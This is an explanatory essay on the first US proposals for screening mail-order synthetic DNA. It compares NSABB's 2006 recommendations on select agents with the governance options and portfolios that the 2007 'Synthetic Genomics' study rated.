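# The first US proposals for screening synthetic DNA orders: the NSABB report of 2006 and "Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance" of 2007

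## Why did mail-order DNA become a security question?

DNA synthesis means making DNA chemically from a written sequence, without an organism to copy it from. In the early 2000s, a growing number of companies, known as providers, began selling synthetic genes to laboratories by mail order. This saved biologists a great deal of time, but it also raised the worry that someone could order the genetic material of a dangerous virus.

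Two US documents proposed ways for providers to check DNA orders, at a time when neither industry nor government had a common standard for doing so. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that could be misused, approved "Addressing Biosecurity Concerns Related to the Synthesis of Select Agents" in October 2006 and dated it December (the 2006 report). Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could do severe harm, so US law restricts their possession, use and transfer. In October 2007, *Synthetic Genomics*, by Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues (the 2007 study), set out 17 options for governing the technology. It came out of a 20-month project funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

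### How a researcher orders DNA

DNA is a chain built from four chemical units called bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T, so a string of letters can describe any gene. A researcher enters that string on a provider's website, and the provider makes the molecule in a specialized facility and ships it. At Blue Heron Biotechnology, a provider in Bothell, Washington, this took about six to eight weeks. Garfinkel and colleagues compared a six-week order with a conventional laboratory project that took three years to produce the equivalent DNA.

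Providers sold two kinds of synthetic DNA. Oligonucleotides, or oligos, are short pieces of roughly 15 to 100 bases, which laboratories use in diagnostic tests and other routine work. They made up most of the market, and customers expected fast delivery. Gene-length DNA runs to hundreds or thousands of base pairs (a base pair is one rung of the double helix, and the usual unit of length). The longest piece on record in 2007 was a 52,000-base-pair strand from Blue Heron.

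Laboratories could also make oligos on a benchtop machine, but many universities had stopped using theirs because companies made oligos for less money and often faster. American researchers had come to depend on commercial suppliers, so checking orders would cover most of what they used.

That check can take two forms. In sequence screening, the provider uses software to compare the ordered sequence with known sequences of concern, such as those of listed pathogens. In customer screening, the provider or someone else establishes who is ordering and whether that person has a legitimate use for the DNA. Neither is enough on its own. A match may be a false alarm, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, or it may be real but come from a scientist working on a vaccine. Garfinkel and colleagues expected that, with good software, real matches from legitimate researchers would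 far outnumber all others, and software cannot tell such a researcher from an impostor. Oligos were harder to screen than genes because a short stretch of a common gene can look virtually the same in a pathogen and a benign organism, and there were far more orders to check.

In July 2006, John Mulligan, Blue Heron's chief executive, told NSABB how his company screened orders. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2006), the company compared every order with a database of select agent sequences, and an employee with a doctorate reviewed each match. Most matches turned out not to be select agent genes. The rest went to a second review, and sometimes the company phoned the customer to discuss the order. Blue Heron had never received an order that the select agent regulations would have barred it from filling. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that providers were doing many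 checks to guard against something very rare.

Some companies did not screen their orders. Mulligan attributed this to cost, effort and fear of liability, and he argued that a provider who screened badly might face more legal exposure than one who did not screen at all. Market conditions also made voluntary screening harder to afford. By his account, 30 to 50 companies, most of them very small, shared about $30 million of business a year, and prices were falling by 30 to 50 percent annually.

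The 2007 study has the fullest count of suppliers. It lists 24 firms in the United States that could supply gene-length DNA and 21 elsewhere: five in Germany, four in Canada, two each in China, France and Russia, and one each in six other countries. These are minimums, since the study left out any firm whose abilities could not be confirmed. An American rule alone would have reached only about half of the known suppliers. Garfinkel and colleagues thought unilateral measures would still be worth something, though less than international ones. Mulligan expected the industry to shrink to between two and four major companies within several years, which would make orders easier to watch, but he considered complete control implausible because the underlying technology had spread so widely.

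### A route that needed no sample

US law already regulated dangerous pathogens, but it had developed to control physical samples. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress passed a bioterrorism act in 2002 that extended federal control of select agents from transfers to possession. Under the resulting Select Agent Rules, a laboratory had to register with the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture, and the Department of Justice ran a database check on the people who needed access. The Rules also set requirements for safety and physical security.

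Such controls work well when the only way to get a pathogen is to take it from someone who has it or find it in nature. DNA synthesis offered another way, starting from the pathogen's genome sequence. Restricting access to sequences was unattractive because a National Academies panel had recommended in 2004 that scientists keep open access to pathogen genomes, according to *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea 2007), a report for Congress. Intervening when someone ordered the DNA was more promising.

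The Rules covered some synthetic DNA, though Garfinkel and colleagues described it as only a small portion of the genetic sequence of the listed pathogens. No provision explicitly required a company to screen its orders, as David Relman, the chair of NSABB's working group on the subject, pointed out in July 2006. He also noted that screening was "not a standard practice among vendors" (Relman, 2006, in *Working Group on Synthetic Genomics*). A company could therefore break the law on select agents without knowing what it had made.

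Three published studies turned the security of mail-order DNA from a specialists' concern into a public one. In 2002 a team led by Eckard Wimmer at the State University of New York reported that it had synthesized infectious poliovirus, which had taken about a year. In 2003 a group at what became the J. Craig Venter Institute reported that it had synthesized phiX174, a virus that infects bacteria, in about two weeks. In October 2005 *Science* published the reconstruction of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic.

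The Secretary of Health and Human Services consulted NSABB before the influenza paper was published, apparently for the first time on any research result. The board's members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and asked for an editorial on the security implications to run alongside the paper. The government added the reconstructed virus to the select agent list the same month.

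The experts whom Garfinkel and colleagues consulted judged that for the next five years, constructing an infectious virus would remain harder than obtaining one from nature or laboratory stocks, with a few important exceptions. They thought construction might become the easier route within ten years. An industry analysis that the study cites estimated that the cost of gene synthesis had fallen fifty-fold over 15 years. The case for screening in 2006 rested mostly on that trend and partly on the few exceptions, so people who doubted the trend had reason to doubt that screening was urgent.

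### Earlier proposals

The first proposals came from scientists in synthetic biology, a young field that tries to make the engineering of living systems more systematic. Participants at its first international meeting, held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in June 2004, raised some worries about risk, but the meeting did not set out to produce policy recommendations, according to *Starting from scratch* (2004), a *Nature* news feature. Straight afterwards, George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, wrote "A Synthetic Biohazard Non-Proliferation Proposal", which called for oversight of DNA synthesis machines and for screening of DNA orders for select agent sequences.

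Church worried about accidents as well as attacks. In a June 2004 *EE Times* article, reposted in *Will synthetic biology spawn biohackers?* (McCullagh, 2004), he compared the possible misuse of synthetic biology with the danger from nuclear weapons. He said that even without terrorists or teenage hackers, biologists would make things whose properties they had not foreseen.

Church's plan needed a regulator, but two years later a group at the University of California, Berkeley looked for measures that could work without one. Before the field's second international meeting, Keasling and Endy explained in *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity and Biosafety* that most ideas for improving security would require new regulations, laws or treaties, but that scientists could adopt some on their own. Stephen Maurer, Keith Lucas and Starr Terrell of Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy drafted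 a white paper for debate at the meeting, and OpenWetWare's *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity resolutions* (2006) reproduces text from its summary.

The white paper's boldest proposal was for researchers to boycott any gene synthesis company that had not adopted the best current screening practice by January 1, 2007. Maurer argued that a few companies were gaining an advantage over competitors by skipping procedures that most of the industry followed, and that a boycott would remove that advantage. The white paper also called for better watch-lists of sequences, a confidential hotline for anyone planning a risky experiment, and a formal duty on scientists to investigate and report dangerous behavior.

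Some colleagues who commented on the draft were not persuaded. Endy called the deadline arbitrary. Natalie Kuldell asked who would speak for "the community" in defining best practice, and Ken Oye suggested looking at how earlier secondary boycotts had turned out. Probably the most awkward question, raised in another comment, was what share of synthesis orders synthetic biologists placed, since providers could ignore them if the share was small.

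More than 300 people attended the meeting in Berkeley on May 20–22, 2006. The day before it opened, a coalition of 38 organizations demanded public debate, regulation and oversight of the field, in a news release preserved in Sciences Citoyennes' *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006). The coalition did not get regulation. The conferees pledged to develop better screening tools but decided against adopting Maurer's code of conduct, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Stephen M. Maurer, J.D*.

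The result was a draft statement, OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006). Its signatories would support an open working group to improve screening software and make it freely available. They would also support having every commercial provider check both customers and orders. They would "encourage" people to avoid companies that did not check systematically, which kept the boycott as a recommendation but set no date for it.

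The draft cites a *New Scientist* survey from November 2005 in which only five of twelve companies systematically checked their orders. The white paper, by contrast, says that most companies screened and a few did not, and the 2007 study contains a guess that perhaps a quarter of US gene firms did not. Twelve companies is a small sample, and practice may have changed in two years. Nobody at the time seems to have had a reliable figure.

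In June 2006 several providers founded the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis (ICPS) to pool their work on screening software, make it cheaper to run and give the government a single point of contact. In 2007 "DNA Synthesis and Biological Security", a *Nature Biotechnology* article by Hubert Bügl and colleagues, including Mulligan, Church and Endy, described a possible framework for screening orders. By the time "Synthetic Genomics" appeared later that year, academics and companies had endorsed the basic idea of screening, and the open questions were who should have to do it, to what standard, and who should pay.

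### Two projects, many of the same people

Between April 2002 and January 2003, a National Academies committee led by Gerald Fink of MIT considered how to reduce the threat of bioterrorism without hindering biology. It made seven recommendations, including the creation of a national advisory board. In response, the Secretary of Health and Human Services chartered NSABB in March 2004. The charter provided for up to 25 voting members from outside the federal government, plus non-voting *ex officio* members from the agencies that conduct or support life science research.

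The board launched its working group on synthetic genomics in November 2005 under Relman, a physician. Eight voting members served on it with 14 federal representatives, from bodies including the Departments of Defense and Justice and the intelligence community. The group's first task was to decide whether the existing controls on select agents were still adequate and to recommend remedies, which led to the 2006 report. A second phase would cover synthetic biology more broadly.

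The Sloan project had started slightly earlier. Garfinkel and Friedman worked at the Venter Institute, Endy at MIT and Epstein at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They held three workshops: one on synthesis technology (including what screening software could do), one on risks and benefits, and one on governance. In December 2006 they presented their preliminary options to a larger invited meeting and revised them in response. According to the Berkeley draft, the study's materials were due by November 2006, so the final report came almost a year late.

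The 2006 report and the 2007 study involved some of the same people. Each of the study's workshops had government observers, most of whom were *ex officio* members of NSABB. Mulligan, Church and the virologist Ralph Baric belonged to the study's core group of 18, and Mulligan and Baric also briefed NSABB in July 2006. Endy co-directed the study and collected comments on the Berkeley declaration. This overlap probably helped each group learn quickly what the other knew. It also makes any agreement between the report and the study weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

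| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Wimmer's team reports the synthesis of poliovirus |
| 2003 | Venter's group reports the synthesis of phiX174 |
| March 2004 | The Secretary of Health and Human Services charters NSABB |
| June 2004 | Synthetic biologists hold their first international meeting; Church's proposal follows |
| June 30–July 1, 2005 | NSABB meets for the first time |
| September 26–27, 2005 | The Sloan study holds its first workshop |
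| October 2005 | *Science* publishes the 1918 influenza reconstruction |
| November 2005 | NSABB launches its working group on synthetic genomics |
| February 27–28, 2006 | The study holds its second workshop |
| April 2006 | Maurer, Lucas and Terrell circulate the Berkeley white paper |
| May 20–22, 2006 | The Second Synthetic Biology Meeting takes place in Berkeley |
| May 31–June 1, 2006 | The study holds its third workshop |
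| June 2006 | Providers found ICPS |
| October 25, 2006 | NSABB unanimously adopts its report, with minor edits |
| December 4, 2006 | The study's authors present preliminary options to an invited meeting |
| December 2006 | Date on NSABB's final report |
| 2007 | Bügl and colleagues publish the ICPS framework |
| October 2007 | Garfinkel and colleagues publish the 2007 study |

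## What did the NSABB recommend in 2006, and why?

NSABB's working group first asked whether the Select Agent Rules covered agents made from synthetic DNA. By March 2006 it had tentatively concluded that they did, at least on paper. Relman told the board that the rules applied to certain genetic material whether a laboratory had synthesized it or obtained it by older methods. But providers, scientists and the responsible agencies disagreed about which material that was.

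The working group set out its findings and four recommendations in the October draft of NSABB's *Addressing Biosecurity Concerns Related to the Synthesis of Select Agents* (2006). The final report in December kept the four recommendations but set stricter terms for providers.

### The dispute over "can produce"

The Rules covered nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) that "can produce infectious forms of any of the select agent viruses". Some viral genomes can start an infection in a suitable cell on their own, while others need something else from the virus to be present. A provider could reasonably wonder whether "can produce" covered only the first kind, or any genome from which a skilled scientist might eventually recover a virus.

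The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the human-health side of the select agent program, took the narrow view. Mark Hemphill (2006), its policy chief for select agents, told the board in *Select Agent Rules* that the Rules covered intrinsically infectious viral genomes and genetic material that could express a working toxin, but not other genomes, whole or partial. The Rules also applied to any select agent made from DNA, whatever the source of the DNA.

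According to Hemphill, officials had also considered tests based on the number of nucleotides, the percentage of a genome, and the presence of a "virulence factor" sufficient to cause disease. They settled on the ability to produce virus because the 2002 act required them to consider how contagious an agent was and what exposure to it would do, and a molecule that cannot cause disease ranks low on both. They also wanted to avoid disrupting legitimate research. People whom the working group consulted likewise said the Rules were meant to cover the last step before someone had a working agent, not the many ordinary research materials that come earlier.

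On this reading, NSABB counted about a dozen viruses whose intact genomes the Rules covered, plus the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, which had its own entry. The full list had 72 agents and toxins. The number of covered genomes could grow, because the Rules applied to any nucleic acid capable of producing a select agent, and scientists could discover that capability in a genome previously thought to lack it. The Rules could therefore keep up with science without being amended, but this left providers unsure what they could ship without prior authorization. The term "select agent virus" was also unclear, since the Rules did not specify how far a virus could differ from the listed one and still count.

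When the government finalized the Rules in 2005, some commenters asked it to require providers to test orders for select agent sequences. The agencies did not add the requirement. They replied, in a passage that Relman showed the board, that it was "incumbent upon" manufacturers to know what they were manufacturing. This left providers with no explicit duty to check their orders, and the working group learned that some did not feel legally obliged to know what they were making.

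### Three concerns

The working group's most immediate concern was how easily someone could acquire the genetic material of a select agent. Suppliers around the world sold the equipment and ingredients for making DNA. Ordering DNA did not require the specialist skill still needed to turn it into a virus. Even providers that screened orders carefully could find the results hard to interpret.

Unclear rules made this worse, and "can produce" was only one source of confusion. The Commerce Control List, which the Department of Commerce uses to decide which exports need a license, described genetic material differently from the Select Agent Rules. A company could conclude that one allowed a transfer that the other restricted. The working group also objected to a criminal statute on the smallpox virus because it thought the statute could be interpreted in several ways.

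The remaining concern was scientific, as experts did not agree on how to define a select agent by its genetic material or how best to screen for one. Vaccine researchers had already combined material from several select agents into infectious viruses that fit no existing category. A provider could comply with every rule and still ship material for something as dangerous as a listed agent. The working group therefore decided that clarifying the existing rules would not be enough, and added longer-term proposals. It listed all four recommendations in the order it thought the government might take them up.

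### Guidance first, then screening

Recommendation 1, the simplest, was for the Departments of Health and Human Services and Agriculture to issue joint guidance on how the Rules applied to synthetic DNA. The guidance would list the organisms whose genomes the Rules explicitly covered, show where to find a reference sequence for each, and give a contact for questions. The departments would also make researchers and providers more aware of their responsibility to know what they possessed, made or transferred.

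Recommendation 2 dealt with screening itself. In the October draft, NSABB asked federal agencies, working with outside experts, to produce four things:

- a process by which providers would determine which sequences to screen for, "Select Agents or otherwise";
- standards for screening orders and interpreting the results;
- a set of "Points to Consider" for deciding whether the Rules covered material that did not exactly match a reference genome;
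- standards for keeping records of orders for gene-length or genome-length DNA.

The government would then require its grantees and contractors to buy only from providers that followed these standards for screening orders and keeping information about requests for select agent sequences. It would also work with other countries toward universal standards.

The phrase "or otherwise" left room to screen for dangerous sequences outside the select agent list. NSABB wanted screening methods shown to work on longer DNA before anyone considered applying them to oligos, which are short pieces. It expected the government to pay for better sequence databases, better software and more research on virulence, and to coordinate this work with existing private efforts. Providers would keep the records, which NSABB considered the least intrusive arrangement.

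The December report differs from the draft most in recommending that the government require providers to screen orders and keep records. In July, Relman told the board that the working group tentatively proposed that the government offer outreach and contribute to best practices. By October, the proposal included a condition that federally funded customers buy from providers that screen. The slides for the board's vote, Relman (2006), in *NSABB Working Group on Synthetic Genomics Recommendations to the Board*, put that condition under the heading "Promote Screening". The proposal still placed no duty on providers themselves, so a company that did without federally funded customers could have declined to screen.

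According to a footnote to the October draft, the board adopted it "with minor edits". This edit was short but significant, because it turned a standard backed by federal purchasing power into a proposed obligation on the whole industry. The change had some basis in the draft, where NSABB had already written that effective compliance might require "audits, fines and/or other legal actions", since fines make little sense unless providers have a duty to comply.

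The purchasing condition was still useful even with a general requirement. An American regulation would have been hard to enforce against a company in Germany or China, but a rule for American grantees could affect any foreign company that wanted their business.

### The 85 percent clause

Recommendation 3 began by calling for the repeal of section 175c of Title 18, the federal criminal code. Congress had passed this section in 2004 as part of an intelligence reform act. The section made it a crime to knowingly produce, synthesize, possess or transfer variola virus, the cause of smallpox, except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Penalties ran from 25 years to life in prison, with fines of up to $2 million. According to a March 2005 *Science* article that Relman showed the board, even many bioweapons experts had not noticed the provision when it passed.

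The difficulty lay in the U.S. Code's definition. The first half covers any virus that can give people smallpox. The second half adds "any derivative of the variola major virus" that has over 85 percent of the gene sequence of either variola major or variola minor, the two forms of the smallpox virus.

Vaccinia, a much milder relative of variola that manufacturers use to make smallpox vaccine, does not cause smallpox, so the first half of the definition does not cover it. Whether it exceeds the 85 percent threshold depends on how one measures similarity. To take invented figures, suppose that a harmless virus has counterparts to 90 percent of variola's genes, all of similar length, and that each counterpart matches the original in 90 percent of its letters. Counting shared genes gives 90 percent, which is over the threshold, but counting matching letters across all of variola's genes gives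 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), which is under it. NSABB noted that many regions of the variola genome were well over 85 percent similar to sequences in relatively harmless viruses. The Justice Department's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008), a legal opinion for the health department, reported that scientists had no agreed way to interpret such comparisons, and that by at least one method other viruses in the family might exceed the threshold.

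NSABB concluded that the clause might make criminals of people developing smallpox vaccine. It called the threshold arbitrary and argued that science did not yet allow a "meaningful definition of an agent based solely on sequence homology". The working group had also become firmer on this point since July, when it had suggested only that lawmakers consider re-examining the language.

The word "solely" somewhat overstates the case. The second half of the definition covers a virus only if it is also a "derivative" of variola major, so vaccinia's percentage does not matter if it is not a derivative. Congress had left the word undefined, and nobody knew whether any of variola's relatives had evolved from it. The Justice Department eventually dealt with the problem without a repeal, by reading "derivative" to mean something made from variola by human manipulation. It added that even on the broadest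 reading, it did not believe anyone then working with the animal viruses could be prosecuted, because the crime required knowledge and scientists had identified no natural descendant of variola. The danger to vaccine researchers was therefore probably smaller than NSABB feared, though a possible 25-year sentence could still deter people without legal advice. The narrow reading also does not address NSABB's more basic complaint that 85 percent is an arbitrary place to draw a line between viruses.

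NSABB thought repeal would do little harm because other criminal laws already covered the misuse of variola. One section of the code made it a crime to develop or hold a biological agent as a weapon, or to knowingly possess one of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justified. Another made it a crime to possess a select agent without registration or to transfer one to an unregistered person.

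This answers the question of whether misuse would still be a crime, but Congress had been more concerned with how severely to punish it. In 2004 the Justice Department testified that unregistered possession of variola carried at most five years in prison and that such penalties did not reflect the threat. The *Science* article also identified the explicit ban on synthesis as the new element in the law. A supporter of section 175c could have accepted all of NSABB's points about sequence homology and still preferred to rewrite the definition and keep the penalties.

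The rest of Recommendation 3 was less contentious. Federal biosafety guidelines already mentioned synthetic DNA, but NSABB wanted the government to check that the guidance was adequate and that the people who needed it understood it. Many newcomers to the field were engineers, whose training did not routinely include biosafety. Others were high school students and undergraduates, who might have no close connection to an Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC), the local body that reviews the safety of genetic research. Even working scientists were unsure when to consult one. The Department of Commerce would continue to reconcile its export list with the Select Agent Rules.

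### From names to functions

The select agent list identifies organisms mostly by name, but NSABB doubted that a name was a good guide to danger, even for natural organisms. Microbes acquire genes from one another, and strains of a single species can differ greatly in their ability to cause disease. Synthetic organisms made the problem worse, because a genome put together from several sources may not belong to any named species. Such an organism could be as harmful as a select agent without being covered by the list.

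Measuring similarity to a listed genome does not solve this, because two viruses can share most of their sequence and still affect people very differently, as the vaccinia case shows. The working group also worried that an engineered agent might behave like a select agent without being recognizable as one from its sequence.

NSABB preferred to regulate genetic material by what it would do. Under Recommendation 4, the government would convene experts to examine whether the existing classification could cope with expected scientific advances, and whether a system based on predicted properties, such as virulence, could replace the list. The government would also consider how any change would affect other countries. NSABB imagined several tiers of control, stricter for greater risks, and expected this to be more effective and less onerous than a single list.

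Nobody could make the predictions that NSABB's alternative required. In July, Relman had described the ability to predict an agent's behavior from its sequence as "inadequate", and the December report added passages, not in the October draft, on how hard it is to predict virulence from sequence. Federal efforts to rank natural agents by risk had also produced very uncertain estimates, which failed to separate many agents on the list from others that were not on it. Because this ignorance undermined NSABB's alternative as well as the 85 percent clause, the board recommended a study and more research funding and did not propose a new system outright.

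Rejecting sequence homology as a definition is consistent with recommending screening, which relies on comparing sequences, because a match has different consequences in each case. When a provider's software flags an order, a person can review it and telephone the customer, so a false alarm takes some time to resolve. Under section 175c, the percentage of similarity between sequences could help determine whether someone had committed a serious crime.

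### The options NSABB rejected

The working group also considered five stronger measures that scientists and policy analysts had proposed:

- restricting access to new sequence information about select agents;
- monitoring sales of the chemicals and equipment used to synthesize DNA;
- tracking researchers and students who used the technology or had trained in it, with or without their consent;
- extending the Select Agent Rules to the genomes of all select agents;
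- defining select agents by their sequence.

NSABB rejected them all with the same explanation, that each was infeasible, likely to be ineffective or an undue hindrance to research, and that in some cases the science was not ready. It did not say which objection applied to which measure, though its wider discussion gives some indication. Major sources of the key materials lay outside the United States, so American officials could not have monitored them. Covering every genome would have placed many routine research materials under controls designed for the final step toward a working agent. A definition by sequence would have repeated the mistake that NSABB saw in section 175c.

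The case against restricting sequence data and tracking people is weaker. The working group's advisers had said that the main reason to invest in synthetic genomics was to make research more efficient, and warned that badly designed regulation could undo this benefit. That is a reason for caution about any new rule, including the screening requirement that NSABB added in December.

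## What options did the 2007 study set out, and how did it rate them?

Garfinkel and colleagues rated 17 options one at a time, whereas NSABB had given a single explanation for rejecting five measures. They recommended none of the options because they expected policymakers to differ in their values and in how much risk they would accept. They did offer three sample packages, which they called portfolios.

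### How the ratings worked

The options apply to three groups: companies that sell synthetic DNA, owners of the benchtop machines that make it, and the people who use it. Eight options concern suppliers, because the study considers the same four measures separately for companies that sell gene-length DNA and those that sell oligos. Three concern machines and the chemicals they need, and six concern users and their institutions.

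The study rated each option against three goals: improving biosecurity, keeping laboratory workers safe, and protecting people and the environment outside the laboratory. Each option got two ratings per goal, one for preventing incidents and one for helping to respond to them. Four other ratings covered the cost to government and industry, interference with research, whether the option could work without more research, and whether it would promote useful applications. That makes ten ratings for each option and 170 in all.

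The scale had five levels, from minimally effective to most effective, plus a mark for "not relevant". It showed which options did better but not by how much, so readers could not add up the ratings to find the best one. The authors thought that greater precision was impossible. They judged that synthesis was then rarely the easiest way to obtain a pathogen, though it might become so within ten years. They could not say how likely anyone was to attempt it. In *Synthetic Biology*, Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues (2008) gave the period as five to ten years.

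"Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance" advised policymakers to choose measures that suited current technology and revisit them within several years, because the risk was expected to change. It noted that the United States had repeatedly relaxed its rules on genetic engineering since the 1970s as experience showed that the work could be done safely. It left open whether the options should be law or voluntary practice.

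### One order under four options

Suppose a vaccine researcher at a university orders a gene from a listed pathogen. If the Select Agent Rules covered that gene, they would still apply. The four supplier options differ in what else would happen.

Under option I-1, the provider would have to run the sequence through approved screening software, which would flag it. Better software would flag it too, because the match is correct. The provider would then have to check whether the researcher was legitimate, which would take some time on a first order and less on later ones. If the order looked suspicious enough, the provider would call the FBI. Otherwise it would make the gene and send the screening results with it, so that the researcher knew what had arrived.

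Option I-2 would make the university responsible for checking the customer. Its biosafety officer, the person responsible for the safe handling of biological material, would confirm perhaps once a year that the researcher was a legitimate user of synthetic DNA. The provider would check for that approval, possibly an electronic certificate, before filling the order. Nobody would have to examine the sequence, so the pathogen gene would not be flagged, and the provider would turn away only customers without approval. The American Type Culture Collection, a nonprofit supplier of microbes and cells, already required a registered biosafety professional's approval before it shipped potentially hazardous material.

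Option I-3 combines the two. The biosafety official would keep one list of all legitimate users of synthetic DNA and another of those who worked with pathogens or their DNA. When the software flagged the gene, the provider would check whether the vaccine researcher was on the second list. If so, the order could go ahead. If not, the provider would first have to consult the official, who might discover a new project, a mistake or attempted misuse. For some hazardous genes, the provider might also have to ship the order to the official instead of the researcher.

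Under option I-4, nobody would check the order. The provider would register with an agency such as the FBI, record the customer and the sequence, and ship the gene. After a biological attack, investigators could compare the pathogen's sequence with stored orders. They might then visit our researcher, though a match would not prove involvement.

### Why I-3 came out ahead

Garfinkel and colleagues rated I-3 highest for preventing a bioterrorist from buying gene-length DNA, followed by I-1 and then I-2. I-3 covers two gaps: software that identifies dangerous sequences can't tell whether a customer is honest, and a biosafety officer who approves people once a year doesn't know what they are ordering. They also rated I-3 the best of the four options for preventing laboratory accidents, because the officer would hear about anyone who ordered pathogen DNA without being cleared to work with it.

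I-3 was also likely to be the most expensive and burdensome. Large universities could handle the extra step, but many start-up companies had no biosafety officer and would need to hire an independent consultant. "Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance" raised the concern that small firms would make their own DNA if this was too much trouble, leaving fewer orders to check.

I-1 would raise the price of synthetic genes only a little, since several providers already screened orders and remained competitive. It was also among the easiest options to coordinate between countries, because a provider could adjust its software for different national lists. I-2 and I-3 depended on biosafety systems that varied widely. By the study's reasoning, then, I-1 seems better value than I-2, and the choice between I-1 and I-3 depends on whether the additional protection of I-3 is worth its cost.

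Storing orders (I-4) does little to stop an attack directly, but "Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance" says that the records would be one of very few leads after an attack, and that knowing about them might deter some people from ordering. The option was also cheap. Federal law on toxic substances already required companies to keep records for many chemicals for at least five years, though apparently nobody had applied this to DNA providers.

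### What I-1 needed first

"Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance" found the screening software available in 2007 inadequate. The software produced too many errors and left too much for staff to review. It also relied on the select agent list, which the government had not designed for screening. Some sequences from listed organisms are useless for screening because harmless organisms share them, and some genes and pathogens outside the list might deserve attention.

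"Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance" therefore called for a list made specifically for screening, possibly divided into sequences found only in pathogens and sequences also found in harmless organisms. A provider could then treat a match with the first group more seriously. The list would also identify sequences that the Select Agent Rules already covered. A government agency or an advisory body would compile the list, test and certify the screening software, and perhaps carry out random checks that companies were using it.

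The FBI or a similar agency would need to set up the hotline and decide how suspicious an order had to be before a provider reported or refused it. Most correct matches would come from people like the vaccine researcher, so without a threshold a cautious provider might report all of them and a careless one might report none.

### Why oligos came second

Garfinkel and colleagues rated the same four options less effective for oligos, which laboratories also used for many purposes unrelated to building genes. Short sequences cause more false alarms, and there were far more orders to screen.

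Made-up numbers show how these two problems multiply. If a gene company received 1,000 orders a year and its software wrongly flagged 2 percent, its staff would have 20 false alarms to resolve. An oligo company with 100,000 orders and a 5 percent error rate would have 5,000, and less time for each one. "Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance" reached no conclusion on whether I-1 or I-2 was better for oligos, though it still ranked I-3 first.

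Later readers have sometimes missed this distinction. *Safety by design*, an article on biosafety and biosecurity, reports that the study "concluded" that screening by both gene and oligo companies was the most effective and tractable measure. The study did call measures aimed at suppliers of gene-length DNA "top priorities" for preventing misuse, which comes close to a recommendation. But it said only that oligo suppliers were possibly the next best place to intervene, and that it was doubtful that screening their orders was technically feasible.

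### Machines and users

The equipment options were registration of DNA synthesizers (II-1), licensing of their owners (II-2), and licensing that also covered purchases of chemicals and maintenance (II-3). Licensing is stronger than registration because the government can refuse a license. But "Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance" rated both as only minimally to somewhat effective for biosecurity, since the machines were small and widely available, and someone with access to a registered machine could still misuse it. Controls on chemicals would help, but drug manufacturers used the same ones in far larger quantities, so the rules would burden many companies unconnected to DNA synthesis. The record of the Select Agent Rules did little to show whether vetting people worked. The government had checked 14,724 people for access to select agents and turned down 107, only one of them for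 suspected involvement with terrorists, and nobody could know how many others had been deterred from applying.

The six user options were aimed at legitimate researchers, so they mainly served safety. They were university teaching on risks and good practice (III-1), a biosafety manual for synthetic biology (III-2), a clearinghouse where people could report mistakes anonymously (III-3), and three versions of a broader role for Institutional Biosafety Committees (IBCs). In the basic version (III-4), IBCs would consider whether others could misuse the results of an experiment, as well as whether it was safe. The others added a national advisory group for difficult cases (III-5) or stricter enforcement (III-6). The authors considered education especially important for safety. In a survey of students at a 2006 synthetic biology competition, only about 1 percent knew of the 1975 Asilomar conference,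 where scientists laid the foundations of American biosafety practice. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a later critique, says that virtually all the study's options focus on access to synthetic DNA, but the count is 11 of the 17.

### The three portfolios

The first portfolio contains the options the authors thought would bring the most benefit for the least cost and trouble. The others add measures that bring less benefit for the same cost and trouble, for policymakers more worried about the risks.

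| | Portfolio 1 | Portfolio 2 adds | Portfolio 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of gene-length DNA | Screening; stored records | Verification by biosafety officers | – |
| Suppliers of oligos | Stored records | Verification by biosafety officers | Screening |
| DNA synthesizers | – | Licenses for owners | Licenses to buy chemicals and services |
| Users and institutions | Education; biosafety manual | Security review by IBCs, possibly with national review | Clearinghouse; stricter enforcement |

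Portfolio 1 was cheap largely because most suppliers already did what it required. Garfinkel and colleagues estimated that perhaps 25 percent of US gene synthesis firms did not screen orders. They gave no source for the figure, but if it was right, the screening requirement would have changed practice at about six of the 24 US firms they had counted. Many US firms also kept order records already. The record-keeping requirement would ensure that the rest did too, and that the FBI could see the records after an attack.

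One weakness of the portfolio is that it includes mandatory screening even though the authors considered a better list and better software crucial. A government that adopted the portfolio immediately would have required companies to use tools that were not ready.

### How the study differed from NSABB's report

NSABB dealt with this problem by calling for guidance and screening standards before a requirement to screen, and it told federal departments what to do. Garfinkel and colleagues compared a wider range of measures, which helps someone still deciding, but they did not say who should act first.

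The two documents made similar proposals for suppliers, despite their different formats. "Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance" named NSABB among several groups that had already proposed screening, and its Portfolio 1, like NSABB's December report, would require gene suppliers to screen orders and keep records. The 2007 study's main addition was the biosafety officer. Options I-2 and I-3 would make an institution's approval a condition of buying DNA, whereas NSABB had discussed local biosafety committees as a source of advice for researchers.

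The two reports also differed on equipment. NSABB rejected monitoring sales of machines and chemicals, while the 2007 study kept registration and licensing as options and included licensing in two of its three portfolios. But its authors shared much of NSABB's doubt about how well such controls would work, and left them out of the portfolio they considered the best value.

### Who should write the options?

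The technology watchdog ETC Group criticized the study on the day it appeared. Its news release, *Syns of Omission* (2007), argued that options for governing synthetic biology "must not be set by the synthetic biologists themselves". The group called the authors "Synthusiasts" whose main concern was to hold down costs and regulation. It also complained that they had not properly consulted civil society and had ignored who would own the technology and whether the public wanted it.

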